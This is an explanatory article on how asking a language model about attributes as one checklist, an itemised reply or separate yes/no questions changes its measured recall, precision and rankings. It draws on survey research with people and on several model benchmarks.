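# How prompt format changes what a language model appears to know: one checklist or a yes/no question for each attribute

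## What are the two prompt formats, and how are the answers scored?

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the *prompt*. Researchers use prompts to find out which attributes a model assigns to an item. An *attribute* is any property, label or criterion that is either true or false of the item, such as "political" for a news story or "can fly" for a bird. An evaluator can list several attributes in one prompt and ask which apply, or ask about each attribute in a separate prompt. The same model often answers differently in the two formats, so the results of a test of what it knows about an item depend partly on the format.

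Take a penguin and ten attributes. Four are true: it has feathers, lays eggs, swims and eats fish. Six are false: it can fly, has teeth, has fur, has gills, has four legs, lives wild at the North Pole. A *list prompt* shows all ten together:

```
Which of the attributes below are true of a penguin?
Reply with the attributes that apply, separated by commas,
and write nothing else.

has feathers
can fly
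lays eggs
has teeth
swims
has fur
has gills
eats fish
has four legs
lives wild at the North Pole
```

The evaluator counts any attribute missing from the reply as a "no". *Separate yes/no questions* take ten prompts instead of one. Here is the prompt for feathers:

```
Is the attribute below true of a penguin?
Reply with "Yes" or "No" and write nothing else.

has feathers
```

The other nine prompts differ only in the last line. Each prompt goes to the model in a fresh context that contains neither the other nine attributes nor the model's answers about them.

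The two formats differ in two ways. In the list prompt, the model selects attributes, and leaving one unselected counts as an answer, whereas a yes/no question requires an explicit verdict. The list prompt also presents all ten attributes together, while the yes/no format asks about each in a separate prompt. If the scores differ, we cannot determine from the comparison alone which difference was responsible.

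A third design pulls them apart. In an *itemised reply* the model sees the whole list, as before, but has to write a verdict on every line:

```
For each attribute below, state whether it is true of a penguin.
Copy every attribute onto its own line and write "Yes" or "No"
after it. Do not skip any.
```

The same ten lines follow. An itemised reply has the same context as a list prompt but a different reply rule. Separate yes/no questions use the itemised reply's rule in a different context.

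| Format | Attributes in view | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| List prompt | all ten | the attributes that apply |
| Itemised reply | all ten | a verdict on each of the ten |
| Separate yes/no questions | one per prompt | one verdict per prompt |

In *SATA-BENCH*, a set of 1,604 "select all that apply" questions, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tell the model in their main runs that every question has at least two correct answers. Their yes/no prompt, in which the model sees one option as a "statement" and judges whether it answers the question correctly, doesn't include this hint. This third difference between the formats is easy to overlook. They also tried a prompt in which the model evaluates each option individually before it answers. The reply looks itemised, but only the list of letters counts as the answer, so the reply rule is still selection.

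### One token at a time

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. So everything the model has already written becomes part of its input.

This gives the difference in context an exact form. Write $x_j$ for the question about attribute $j$ (the item comes with it), $y_j$ for the verdict on it, and $m$ for the number of attributes, ten in the penguin's case. With separate questions, the probability of a whole set of verdicts is

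$$P_{\text{separate}}(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(y_j\mid x_j)$$

and with a joint reply in a single context it is

$$P_{\text{joint}}(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\,x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

Both formulas are adapted from *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026), whose experiments have models predict numbers rather than attributes. The joint formula is the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about the model. The separate formula holds because the evaluator ran the test in ten unconnected contexts.

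The joint formula conditions each answer on the whole list $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and on the model's earlier answers, while the separate formula includes neither. In the joint format, the model judges "has fur" with "has feathers" also in its context. If it has already written "has feathers: Yes", that answer is there too, whereas in separate contexts it can affirm both attributes without the two answers ever appearing together. Earlier answers can also mislead the model, since a wrong "can fly: Yes" stays in the context while it writes the rest of the reply. The order of the attributes can therefore change a joint reply but not separate answers.

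The joint formula fits an itemised reply as it stands. For a list prompt it needs a small change, because the model writes names and not verdicts. If it writes the names $n_1,\dots,n_k$ and then stops, the probability of that reply is

$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(n_i\mid n_1,\dots,n_{i-1},\,x_1,\dots,x_m)\right]\times P(\text{stop}\mid n_1,\dots,n_k,\,x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

The probability of a checklist answer includes no factor for "lays eggs: No". If a model writes "has feathers, swims" and stops, the evaluator scores ten answers, counting the two named attributes as "Yes" and inferring "No" for the other eight from the stop. The names also compete with each other. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* that the probabilities at each step must sum to one, so a model that puts 60% on one label has only 40% left for all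 the others, no matter how sure it would be of each one separately. In a yes/no question, "Yes" competes mainly with "No".

### Where evaluators meet the choice

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large early comparison of models, distinguishes a "separate" way of running multiple-choice fact tests from a "joint" one. In the separate way, the evaluator attaches each answer option to the question individually and computes the probability the model assigns to it. In the joint way, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. The choice changed accuracy significantly, and neither way was consistently better. In those tests, the model picked one option per question. When several options can be true, as in *SATA-BENCH*, the reply rule also matters.

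The two formats are probably most alike in text labelling. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, label Polish texts for 24 emotions and related qualities. One of their prompts asks for an itemised reply, with true or false for every label in a single structured output, and the alternative asks one yes/no question per label. The itemised version also requires the model to produce a well-formed structure. One of their small models could not do that reliably, so they used it only in the yes/no runs. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) makes a similar comparison with tweets about content moderation, coding either one variable per prompt (such as relevance or topic) or several together.

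In simulated surveys, a model answers as a described person would. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *SCBO* that these surveys usually ask one question per prompt, which is expensive because every prompt repeats the description of the respondent. For the World Values Survey, they report that this description averages 491 tokens and the question 71. Predicting every answer of every respondent this way would take 25 million prompts and cost at least $11,126 on GPT-6 Astra.

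*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for running questionnaires on models, distinguishes three ways to present questions. In the "single-item" format, the model gets each question in a fresh context. In a "battery", it answers all the questions in one response. In the "sequential" format, it gets the questions one by one in the same conversation, so it sees its earlier answers but not the later questions. For 16 questions to one simulated respondent, the battery took one call and 723 input tokens, while the single-item format took 16 calls and 4,288 input tokens.

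In rubric grading, a *grader*, a model that marks another model's or a student's work, checks a submission against written criteria. Each yes/no criterion is an attribute of the submission. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) run their graders with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once. The whole-rubric mode still returns one verdict per criterion, so it is an itemised reply and not a list prompt. They treat one criterion at a time as the primary mode because of halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), the grading framework they use, also presents a single criterion and has the grader judge it independently as met or unmet.

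The conventions conflict. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as a default when the description of the respondent is long, mainly because it takes less computation. Rao and Callison-Burch keep criteria separate. Langner and colleagues also ask separately, but avoid much of the extra computation through *prefix caching*, in which the software stores its computations on the part of the prompt that all the questions share. This works best when the attribute is at the very end of the prompt, as in the feathers example. Researchers seem to choose a format to save computation or out of habit about as often as because they think it gives better answers.

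### From replies to scores

Before scoring, the evaluator has to turn the model's output into verdicts, and the choice of method can affect the results. Kreutner and colleagues list three families of method: read the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers, force it to write one of them, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. Xu and colleagues mostly had models write their selections in a fixed notation. Smaller models often failed to do this, so for them Xu and colleagues took the probability of each option as the first token of the reply and selected every option above a cut-off, which they fitted for each model on 100 sample questions. In that set-up, the evaluator's cut-off determines how readily the model affirms an option.

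Now suppose the penguin prompts have come back. (The replies are invented for the arithmetic.) To the list prompt the model replied "has feathers, swims". To the separate questions it replied "Yes" six times: to all four true attributes, and also to "has teeth" and "lives wild at the North Pole". Every verdict falls into one of four classes:

- a *true positive* (TP) is a true attribute that the model affirmed;
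- a *false negative* (FN), or miss, is a true attribute that it did not affirm;
- a *false positive* (FP), or false alarm, is a false attribute that it affirmed;
- a *true negative* (TN) is a false attribute that it did not affirm.

The list reply has 2 true positives, 2 misses, no false alarms and 6 true negatives. The yes/no replies have 4 true positives, no misses, 2 false alarms and 4 true negatives. All the usual measures come from these counts.

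| Measure | Definition | List reply | Yes/no replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attribute accuracy | (TP + TN) / all attributes | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Recall (hit rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0/6 = 0.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/2 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
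| Jaccard index | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Exact match | 1 if all verdicts are right, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count difference | attributes affirmed minus attributes true | −2 | +2 |

The two formats have the same accuracy, and both score zero on exact match, but their errors differ. With the checklist, the model missed half of the attributes that are true of a penguin. With separate questions, it placed penguins at the North Pole. Recall is twice as high with separate questions, so an evaluator who reported only recall would conclude that the model knows twice as much when asked that way. Precision is higher with the checklist, so an evaluator who reported only precision would prefer that format.

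F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is not quite neutral between formats, though people often use it as a neutral compromise. Its formula contains no true negatives, so a miss lowers F1 more than a false alarm does. Both add one error, but a miss also removes one true positive. For the same item and the same number of errors, F1 is always higher for the format in which the model affirms more of the true attributes, which fully explains the difference between 0.80 and 0.67 here. The Jaccard index, which divides the size of the overlap between the affirmed and true sets by the size of their union, favors the same format. On a single item it equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it isn't an independent check.

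Accuracy has a different weakness. It tends to favor answers that select few attributes, because checklists tend to contain more false attributes than true ones. A model that affirmed nothing about the penguin would score 6/10, and it would score 9/10 if only one of the ten attributes were true. Google's teaching material for developers gives an extreme example in which 1% of cases are positive, so a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless.

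The word "accuracy" can also mislead. In scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, the accuracy function computes exact match for items with several labels. One example in the library's documentation, *Metrics and scoring*, has two items with two labels each and one wrong verdict among the four. Per-attribute accuracy would be 0.75, but the function returns 0.5. The library calls the share of wrong verdicts *Hamming loss*, so per-attribute accuracy is one minus the Hamming loss. Both penguin replies have a Hamming loss of 0.2.

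Exact match requires every attribute to be right, so it tends to fall as the list grows. If a model is right on each attribute with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, it gets all ten attributes right only 35% of the time. When errors cluster on a few items, exact match can be much higher at the same per-attribute accuracy, so a format that changes how errors cluster can change exact match without improving per-attribute accuracy. On *SATA-BENCH*, OpenAI's o3 had an average precision of 87.5% and recall of 81.2%, but an exact match of 41.8%.

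With more than one item, the score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the list reply named two of the penguin's four true attributes, and a second item has one true attribute, which the model named. Averaging by item, as Xu and colleagues do, gives a recall of 0.75. Pooling all attributes (*micro-averaging*) gives 3/5, or 0.60. *Macro-averaging* computes the score for each attribute across items and then takes the mean, which gives a rare attribute as much weight as a common one. Empty replies also need a convention, because their precision is zero divided by zero; scikit-learn counts it as 0 by default. An empty reply to a list prompt is one line of text, while the yes/no equivalent is ten separate answers other than yes, so the convention may not affect both formats equally.

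The counting method alone can produce a format effect, even when the model's verdicts are identical. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) scores yes/no questions and multiple-answer questions by the same rule, which treats every answer option as a separate thing to get right. For a yes/no question the options are "yes" and "no", so a right "no" counts as a true positive, and a wrong "no" counts as both a false positive (for "no") and a false negative (for "yes"). Suppose four of ten attributes are correct, and a model affirms two of them, feathers and swimming, and denies everything else. With a list prompt, it gets 2 true positives and 2 false negatives, an F1 of 0.67. With ten yes/no questions, the same verdicts give 8 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, an F1 of 0.80. Before comparing formats, an evaluator should convert every reply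 into the same ten attribute verdicts and count those.

Uncertainty causes a similar problem, which conversion does not fix. Rao and Callison-Burch let their graders answer that they cannot assess a criterion, and exclude those cases from the denominator. A list prompt does not have this option. Attributes that the model rejected, was unsure of or overlooked all look the same in the reply and count as "no". If a model abstains on the hardest attributes when asked about each one separately, its yes/no score covers an easier set of attributes than its list score does.

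## What happens when people are asked in the two ways?

Survey researchers faced this choice decades before language models existed. On paper and later on the web, they usually gave people a checklist and asked them to check all that apply. Checklists are awkward over the telephone, so telephone interviewers asked for a yes or no on each option. Researchers often treated the two kinds of answer as interchangeable, but Seymour Sudman and Norman Bradburn objected in their 1982 book *Asking Questions*. People may leave a box empty because the option doesn't apply to them, because they are undecided, or because they overlooked it, and the researcher can't tell which. When each option has its own "no", a blank is a missing answer. Sudman and Bradburn also expected people to consider an option more carefully if they had to answer yes or no.

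### How large the difference is

In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) made 16 experimental comparisons of the two formats in two web surveys and one paper survey of students at Washington State University. The questions ranged from which food vendors the students used to how the university should adjust its budget, and each had 9 to 15 options. Students marked an average of 4.1 options per question on a checklist and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to every option, a difference of about 7 percentage points per option. Fifteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant, and the other had a p-value of .054. On the web, the yes/no version took about two and a half times as long on average, which Smyth and colleagues thought was too large a difference for the extra clicks alone to explain.

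That result is typical. Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015) reviewed the existing experiments in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* and found that people affirm options 1.42 times as often with yes/no questions as with a checklist. At that rate, if 30% of people tick a box, about 43% would say yes to the same option.

The ranking of the options hardly changes between the two formats. In *Merely Incidental?*, Thomas and Klein compared 182 pairs of percentages from five web experiments, on subjects from corporate protest to kitchen appliances. On average, 44.5% of people ticked an option and 51.7% said yes to it, but the correlation between the formats was .981. These percentages describe groups, so the correlation doesn't show whether any one person would answer consistently in both formats.

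The size of the gap between the formats varies with the question. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025), in *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, randomly assigned 1,008 members of a web panel to one of the formats. The gap was 15.0 percentage points for attitudes toward surveys, 10.6 for what people had done to find work, 7.7 for appliances that came with their home, and 3.2 for apps they had used to buy things. With only one attitude question, we can't tell whether its larger gap comes from the type of question or its topic. The gaps for the two behavior questions also differ from each other more than the gap for the factual question differs from either. The surveys of Smyth and colleagues show a similar contrast at the extremes, with a gap of about 18 points for descriptions of the campus and 2 for students' possessions.

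The Bureau's data also illustrate Sudman and Bradburn's point about empty boxes. In the app question, 14.9% of the checklist group left the checklist blank and 16.0% of the yes/no group answered "no" to every app, so a blank checklist probably meant "none of these". In the job-hunting question, 4.8% left the checklist blank. Only 0.8% of the yes/no group answered "no" throughout, while 5.3% skipped the question, so most of the blank checklists were probably skipped questions too.

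### Pew's experiment and the problem of accuracy

In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Pew Research Center, 2019), Lau and Kennedy asked 4,581 US adults about unwelcome events. One question covered six events that might have happened to the respondent personally, and a later one covered six others that might have happened to the respondent or someone in the immediate family. A random half of the respondents got both questions as checklists, with a "none of these" box at the bottom. The other half chose, for each item, between "Yes, has happened to me" and "No, has not happened to me" (or the family equivalents). Survey researchers use such specific wording to discourage automatic agreement.

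A larger share of people said yes to each of the 12 items than ticked it in the checklist, by 8 percentage points on average. The share who said a health insurer had denied them coverage was 13% with the checklist and 19% with yes/no questions. The figures were 51% and 63% for losing a job and struggling to find another, and 36% and 52% for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which was the largest gap. In an earlier Pew experiment on personal traits, the gap was much larger, with 44% ticking "honor and duty are my core values" in a list and 78% saying yes to it.

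Pew also checked for *primacy effects*, in which people favor whatever comes first, as they should if they skim a checklist. In the family question, the item in first place beat the item in last place by 6.6 points with the checklist and 6.4 with yes/no questions. In the personal question, it did so by 2.6 and 2.2 points. A list of traits showed a primacy effect of 14.4 points in the checklist and none in the yes/no format, but a list of political traits showed almost none in either. Across 21 Pew surveys, the effect averaged 3 points for checklists and 0 for yes/no questions, although those questions also differed in topic and length. Primacy effects can't explain the 8-point gap for unwelcome events, because they were nearly equal in the two formats for those events.

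Lau and Kennedy concluded that the yes/no format was more accurate, and Pew adopted it for its online surveys whenever possible. Lau and Kennedy had no records to check the answers against, so they relied on earlier research suggesting that people conceal undesirable events more often than they invent them, and took the higher yes/no figures to be closer to the truth. This is plausible for addiction treatment. It is less convincing for the item with the largest gap, because few people would hide an overpriced repair, and whether a price was too high is partly a matter of opinion. The argument doesn't apply to "honor and duty", because a yes to that item is flattering.

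A question with a known answer makes a better test. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans which of 12 drinks, including water, they had ever tried. When water had its own question, 99% said they had tried it, but only 93% ticked it in the list. Among adults under 30, 16% left it unticked in the list, while 4% didn't say yes to the separate question. So some people do leave true options unticked. The water question can't show how often people say yes to something false, because everyone has drunk water. Callegaro and colleagues found only a few studies that tried to establish which format was more accurate, and the results of those studies were inconclusive.

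### All the options together, or one at a time

Yes/no questions can also appear in a *grid*, which shows all the options at once, with a "yes" and a "no" beside each. A grid is the human counterpart of an itemised reply. Checklists also show all the options at once but have a different reply rule, so researchers can compare the two formats to see how the reply rule affects answers.

Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, tried this with short lists of well-known shopping websites. Their 201 respondents selected 54.06% of the sites in checklists and 54.11% in grids. In a second survey, of 260 people, they replaced the grid with separate yes/no questions. The rates were 55.4% for the checklist and 58.5% for the separate questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .11).

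They noted that the only earlier studies with gaps above 2 points had asked yes/no questions in a series. But they had calculated the gap in the 2006 student surveys as 0.7 points by dividing the average number of options marked per question by the total number of options across all questions. Dividing by the number of options per question gives the 7-point gap described above. Thomas and Klein also used grids and found a gap of about 7 points.

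The largest gaps come from questions in a series. In *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) asked British adults about eight ways to reduce poverty and eight things they might like about their neighborhood. The average gap between the two formats was 25.0 points for the poverty items and 23.2 for the neighborhood items. On a checklist of effective ways to reduce poverty, 11.5% ticked "increasing income support", but 46.1% said yes when asked whether it would reduce poverty.

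| Experiment | Yes/no questions shown | Options per question | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Sauro, first survey | together | 4 or 6 | 0.05 |
| Smyth and colleagues | together | 9 to 15 | about 7 |
| Thomas and Klein | together | 5 to 20 | 7.2 |
| Lewis and Sauro, second survey | in a series | 4 or 6 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| Lau and Kennedy, unwelcome events | in a series | 6 | 8 |
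| Nicolaas and colleagues | in a series | 8 | 23 to 25 |

The table can't show how much the presentation contributes, because the ranges overlap and the experiments differ in topic, wording and respondents. Even Lewis and Sauro tested the grid and the series in separate surveys. To measure that contribution, a researcher has to vary the presentation independently of the reply rule.

Moon, Keehner and Katz (2020), in *Test Takers’ Response Tendencies in Alternative Item Formats*, came closer to this. They gave adults equivalent math problems as ordinary select-all questions, as grids with a true/false choice on each row, and as grids that did not force a choice. People were more inclined to commit to a response rather than omit it in both kinds of grid, so the layout had an effect even without a forced choice. *Effects of Question Format on Test-Taker Cognition*, a related series of studies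 by Moon, Katz and Keehner, found signs that people approached the formats differently, particularly when unsure of the answer.

### Why do people affirm more options in the yes/no format?

One explanation is *satisficing*, which means stopping at an answer that is good enough. A person given a checklist ticks a few options that clearly fit and moves on. A related explanation is *deeper processing*, in which people who must answer every option think about each one and find more reasons why it applies. On both accounts, the checklist figures are too low. The rival explanation is *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree whatever the content of the question, which would make the yes/no figures too high. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris and Krosnick, 2005) refers to more than five decades of research on how acquiescence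 distorts answers to agree/disagree questions. In the terms used for scoring models, deeper processing should raise recall without raising the false-alarm rate, while acquiescence lowers the response threshold and raises both.

Smyth and colleagues used response times to look for satisficing. Students who spent longer than average on a checklist marked 5.6 options, at least as many as the yes/no group, while faster students marked 3.7. The faster students also favored options near the top of the list in eight of ten questions. In the yes/no format, extra time made little difference (5.2 options against 5.0). Part of the checklist difference may arise because marking more options takes longer, but that wouldn't explain the preference for the top of the list.

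Nicolaas and colleagues repeated these tests and got different results. Their slower checklist respondents still chose only 3.70 of the eight poverty measures on average, against 5.34 for the yes/no group, and the faster ones did not particularly favor the top half of the list. When Thomas and Klein lengthened a list of convenience-store products, people ticked fewer of the original five (2.04 instead of 2.28), while the number of yes answers in the grid did not change significantly. This suggests that long checklists make people miss some items. But even with 20 products, a product's position in the list made no clear difference. People may skim the whole list and tick what stands out, instead of giving up partway down.

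The evidence on acquiescence also conflicts. In two questions, Smyth and colleagues added a third answer, "don't know" or "neutral". If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new answer should have drawn them away from "yes". It didn't, and in one question it drew mostly from "no". Nicolaas and colleagues interviewed 37 people about how they reached their answers. Almost all the careless answers were "yes", and undecided people also chose "yes" much more often than "no". One respondent said, "I just clicked it". However, the researchers had recruited about half of the group because those people had earlier agreed with opposite statements, so the group was unusually prone to saying yes. The interviews show that satisficing can also inflate the number of "yes" answers to yes/no questions, but not how often this happens in an ordinary sample.

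People may also understand the two tasks differently. When asked "Which of these would be effective?", they may compare the ideas and tick only the best ones, but still answer yes to "Would this reduce poverty?" for some of the others. Both answers could then be careful and sincere, and the very large gap for income support would be less surprising.

### What could apply to a language model?

A model doesn't get bored or hurry to finish a questionnaire, so human satisficing can't explain why it might leave true attributes out of a list. Deeper processing does have a counterpart in models. An itemised reply makes the model compute a verdict on every attribute, which a list reply doesn't, so the required reply format can change the computation.

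Acquiescence carries over to models only in part. Nicolaas and colleagues got more yes answers by telephone than on the web, perhaps because an interviewer was present, although an earlier comparison by Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that yes/no questions performed similarly in both. Politeness toward an interviewer is a human motive, but a model could still favor one answer in doubtful cases, and that answer could be "no" as well as "yes". A model could also read "which apply" as a request for the best matches. Sudman and Bradburn's point about unticked boxes applies fully to models.

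Participants in the human experiments can't answer each question in a fresh context, as a model can. They remember the earlier questions, so a series of yes/no survey questions is closer to the sequential format that Kreutner and colleagues describe than to separate prompts.

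## How far do a model's answers differ between formats, and can this change which model looks better?

People affirm more options when each has its own yes/no question than when all are in one checklist, but the ranking of the options barely changes. The effect is less consistent in language models. In one comparison of seven models, separate questions doubled one model's recall and lowered another's, and two models near the bottom of the ranking moved to the top.

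### Seven models on the same questions

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on seven open models (models whose weights anyone can download) with at most 14 billion parameters. Each question asks which options are correct, given a text such as a news report or a European law. Judging by their counts of model runs, they used 1,650 questions, slightly more than the final benchmark contains. The questions have an average of 9.4 options, of which about 3.6 are correct.

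In the joint condition, the prompt contained the text, the question and all the options, and told the model to select every correct answer. Xu and colleagues used their method for small models, which selects every option whose first-token probability exceeds a fitted cut-off, instead of having the model write out a list. In the yes/no condition, the prompt contained the same text and question but only one option at a time. The basic prompts they print for this comparison omit the hint that at least two options are correct, so the hint shouldn't favor either condition.

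The results, in percent, are:

| Model | Recall: joint | Recall: yes/no | Precision: joint | Precision: yes/no | Exact match: joint | Exact match: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 53.2 | 55.9 | 81.5 | 75.5 | 14.73 | 16.48 |
| Llama3-8B | 47.4 | 65.6 | 80.3 | 70.3 | 13.82 | 14.85 |
| Bloomz-7B | 50.8 | 42.7 | 66.1 | 39.8 | 11.27 | 11.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.8 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 8.85 | 0.12 |
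| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 60.6 | 87.8 | 79.8 | 6.30 | 25.64 |
| Phi3-7B | 35.7 | 72.4 | 87.3 | 78.4 | 2.97 | 25.45 |
| Phi4-mini-reasoning | 30.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 51.1 | 2.12 | 4.36 |

When the models were asked about each option separately instead of in one checklist, recall rose in six of the seven and precision fell in all seven. Most of the models therefore affirmed more options, as people also do when asked separate questions, and a larger share of what they affirmed was wrong. Recall rose by less than 3 points in Mistral-8B but by 51 in Phi4-mini-reasoning.

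The extra "yes" answers helped some models and hurt others, depending on how much precision they lost. Phi3-7B's recall doubled in the yes/no format while its precision fell by 9 points, and the number of questions it got completely right rose from 49 to 420. The DeepSeek model, a small Llama model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek R1, also roughly doubled its recall, but its precision fell by 32 points and its completely right questions fell from 146 to 2. The number of options it affirmed was off from the correct number by an average of 5.7 per question, compared with about 5.8 for answering yes to everything. It would still rank first of the seven models in the yes/no format if an evaluator reported only recall.

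Bloomz-7B is the exception. Its recall and precision both fell with separate questions, so the format didn't simply make it more likely to answer yes. Its exact match still rose slightly, by 11 questions, so that measure can be misleading on its own.

### What happens to the ranking

In the joint condition, Mistral-8B has the highest exact match and Qwen2.5-14B comes fifth. With yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-14B comes first and Mistral-8B third. *Spearman's rank correlation* summarizes how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. To compute it, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks and square it:

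| Model | Rank: joint | Rank: yes/no | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Bloomz-7B | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Phi3-7B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Phi4-mini-reasoning | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 54. With *n* = 7 models,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 54}{7\times 48} = 1-\frac{324}{336}\approx 0.04.$$

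A model's rank in one format is therefore almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. Of the 21 pairs among the seven models, 9 change order. Eight of these reversals occur because Qwen2.5-14B and Phi3-7B each overtake the four models that lead in the joint condition. In the ninth, Phi4-mini-reasoning overtakes the DeepSeek model.

Several gaps in exact match are small. Mistral-8B leads Llama3-8B by only 15 questions in the joint condition, and Qwen2.5-14B leads Phi3-7B by 3 in the yes/no condition, so first place is uncertain in both rankings. The reversals are more certain. A score of 15% on 1,650 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the models in each of the nine reversed pairs differ by at least 2.5 points in the joint condition and at least 4 points in the yes/no condition. For example, Mistral-8B beats Qwen2.5-14B by 8.4 points in the joint condition and loses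 to it by 9.2 in the yes/no condition.

The correlation is much less secure, because it depends heavily on two models. Without Qwen2.5-14B and Phi3-7B, the other five keep nearly the same order in both formats, with a correlation of 0.9. Some models respond to the change of format far more than others, and two such models are enough to make a comparison of seven unreliable, but the data don't show that changing the format generally reorders a ranking.

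Whether the two formats rank the models alike also depends on the measure. Both formats put all seven models in the same order by precision, the share of a model's affirmed options that are correct. For recall, the share of correct options that a model affirms, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.68, so models that rank high in one format tend to rank low in the other. For the Jaccard index, the correlation is −0.21.

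### Is the list itself responsible?

In the joint condition, all the options compete for the probability of a single token, whereas evaluators using a list prompt normally have the model write out its list. Xu and colleagues note that this probability is often close to zero beyond the first few options, which makes it hard to find a reliable cut-off. A model that would have written four letters one after another could therefore appear to affirm only one.

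Another method in the same experiment, *Choice Funnel*, which Xu and colleagues propose as an improvement, gives a way to check this. The model still selects from a list, but only one option per round. In each round, the software takes the most probable option, after correcting for the model's preference for certain letters, and removes it from the list before asking again. From the second round on, the list also includes "none of the above". The process stops when that option wins or when a probability cut-off ends it.

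Choice Funnel produced the highest exact match for every model. With it, Phi3-7B scores highest at 29.3%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 27.8% and Mistral-8B at 20.2%. Its ranking of the models has a correlation of 0.93 with the yes/no ranking and −0.04 with the joint ranking. The letter correction can't explain this difference, because the order of the models didn't change when Xu and colleagues applied it to the single first-token reading.

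So the first-token ranking is the one that differs from the others, and much of the reordering probably comes from inferring a whole set of answers from one token, not from showing the options together. The comparison is a poor guide to how large the format effect will be when models write their lists. It also covers only small models, released between 2022 and April 2025.

### Written lists and itemised replies

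Ma and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct, a large open model, label texts from two Reddit datasets in two formats. In one format, the model wrote a list of labels. In the other, the prompt showed a single label and asked whether it was "reasonable". Each prompt included ten worked examples. The labels in one dataset are seven groups of emotions, and those in the other are six moral foundations, such as care and fairness.

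When the same model was asked a separate question about each label instead of being given one checklist, its F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 for emotions and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 for moral foundations. Part of the change may come from the wording, since a label can be reasonable even if the model would not choose to list it.

Separate questions look far better on both datasets by another of Ma and colleagues' measures, *negative log-likelihood*, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and the list scored 24.1 for emotions and 19.7 for moral foundations, while separate questions scored 3.6 and 2.5. But a written list contains no degrees of confidence, so Ma and colleagues had to treat every listed label as nearly certain and every other label as nearly impossible, which the measure penalizes heavily whenever the list is wrong. A simpler measure adds up the distances between the model's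 probability for each label and the share of human annotators who chose it. By that measure, the formats are nearly equal for emotions (1.31 for the list and 1.32 for separate questions), and the list is better for moral foundations (1.07 against 1.27).

Langner and colleagues compared separate questions with an itemised reply on their Polish texts. Gemma3-1B, a model with only a billion parameters, had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.300 with the itemised reply and 0.445 with separate questions. They attribute the difference to common errors in producing structured output. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on labelled examples of the task. The gap nearly vanished on the labels it had trained on, with scores of 0.846 for the itemised reply and 0.866 for separate questions. They also repeated the training with one label left out each time and tested the model on that label. In this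 test, the itemised reply scored 0.340 and separate questions scored 0.178.

The direction of the format effect can therefore depend on a model's training as well as on the dataset. Measuring the effect once and reusing it as a fixed correction is risky, because a later version of the same model may need the opposite correction.

An average can also hide differences between attributes. For PLLuM-8B, a Polish model that Langner and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way, micro-averaged F1 was 0.897 with the itemised reply and 0.898 with separate questions. But with separate questions, F1 was higher on 14 of the 24 labels and lower on 10. It fell from 0.82 to 0.71 for "vulgar" and from 0.67 to 0.53 for "disgusting", and rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for "calm". Someone using the model to find offensive posts would therefore have good reason to care about the format.

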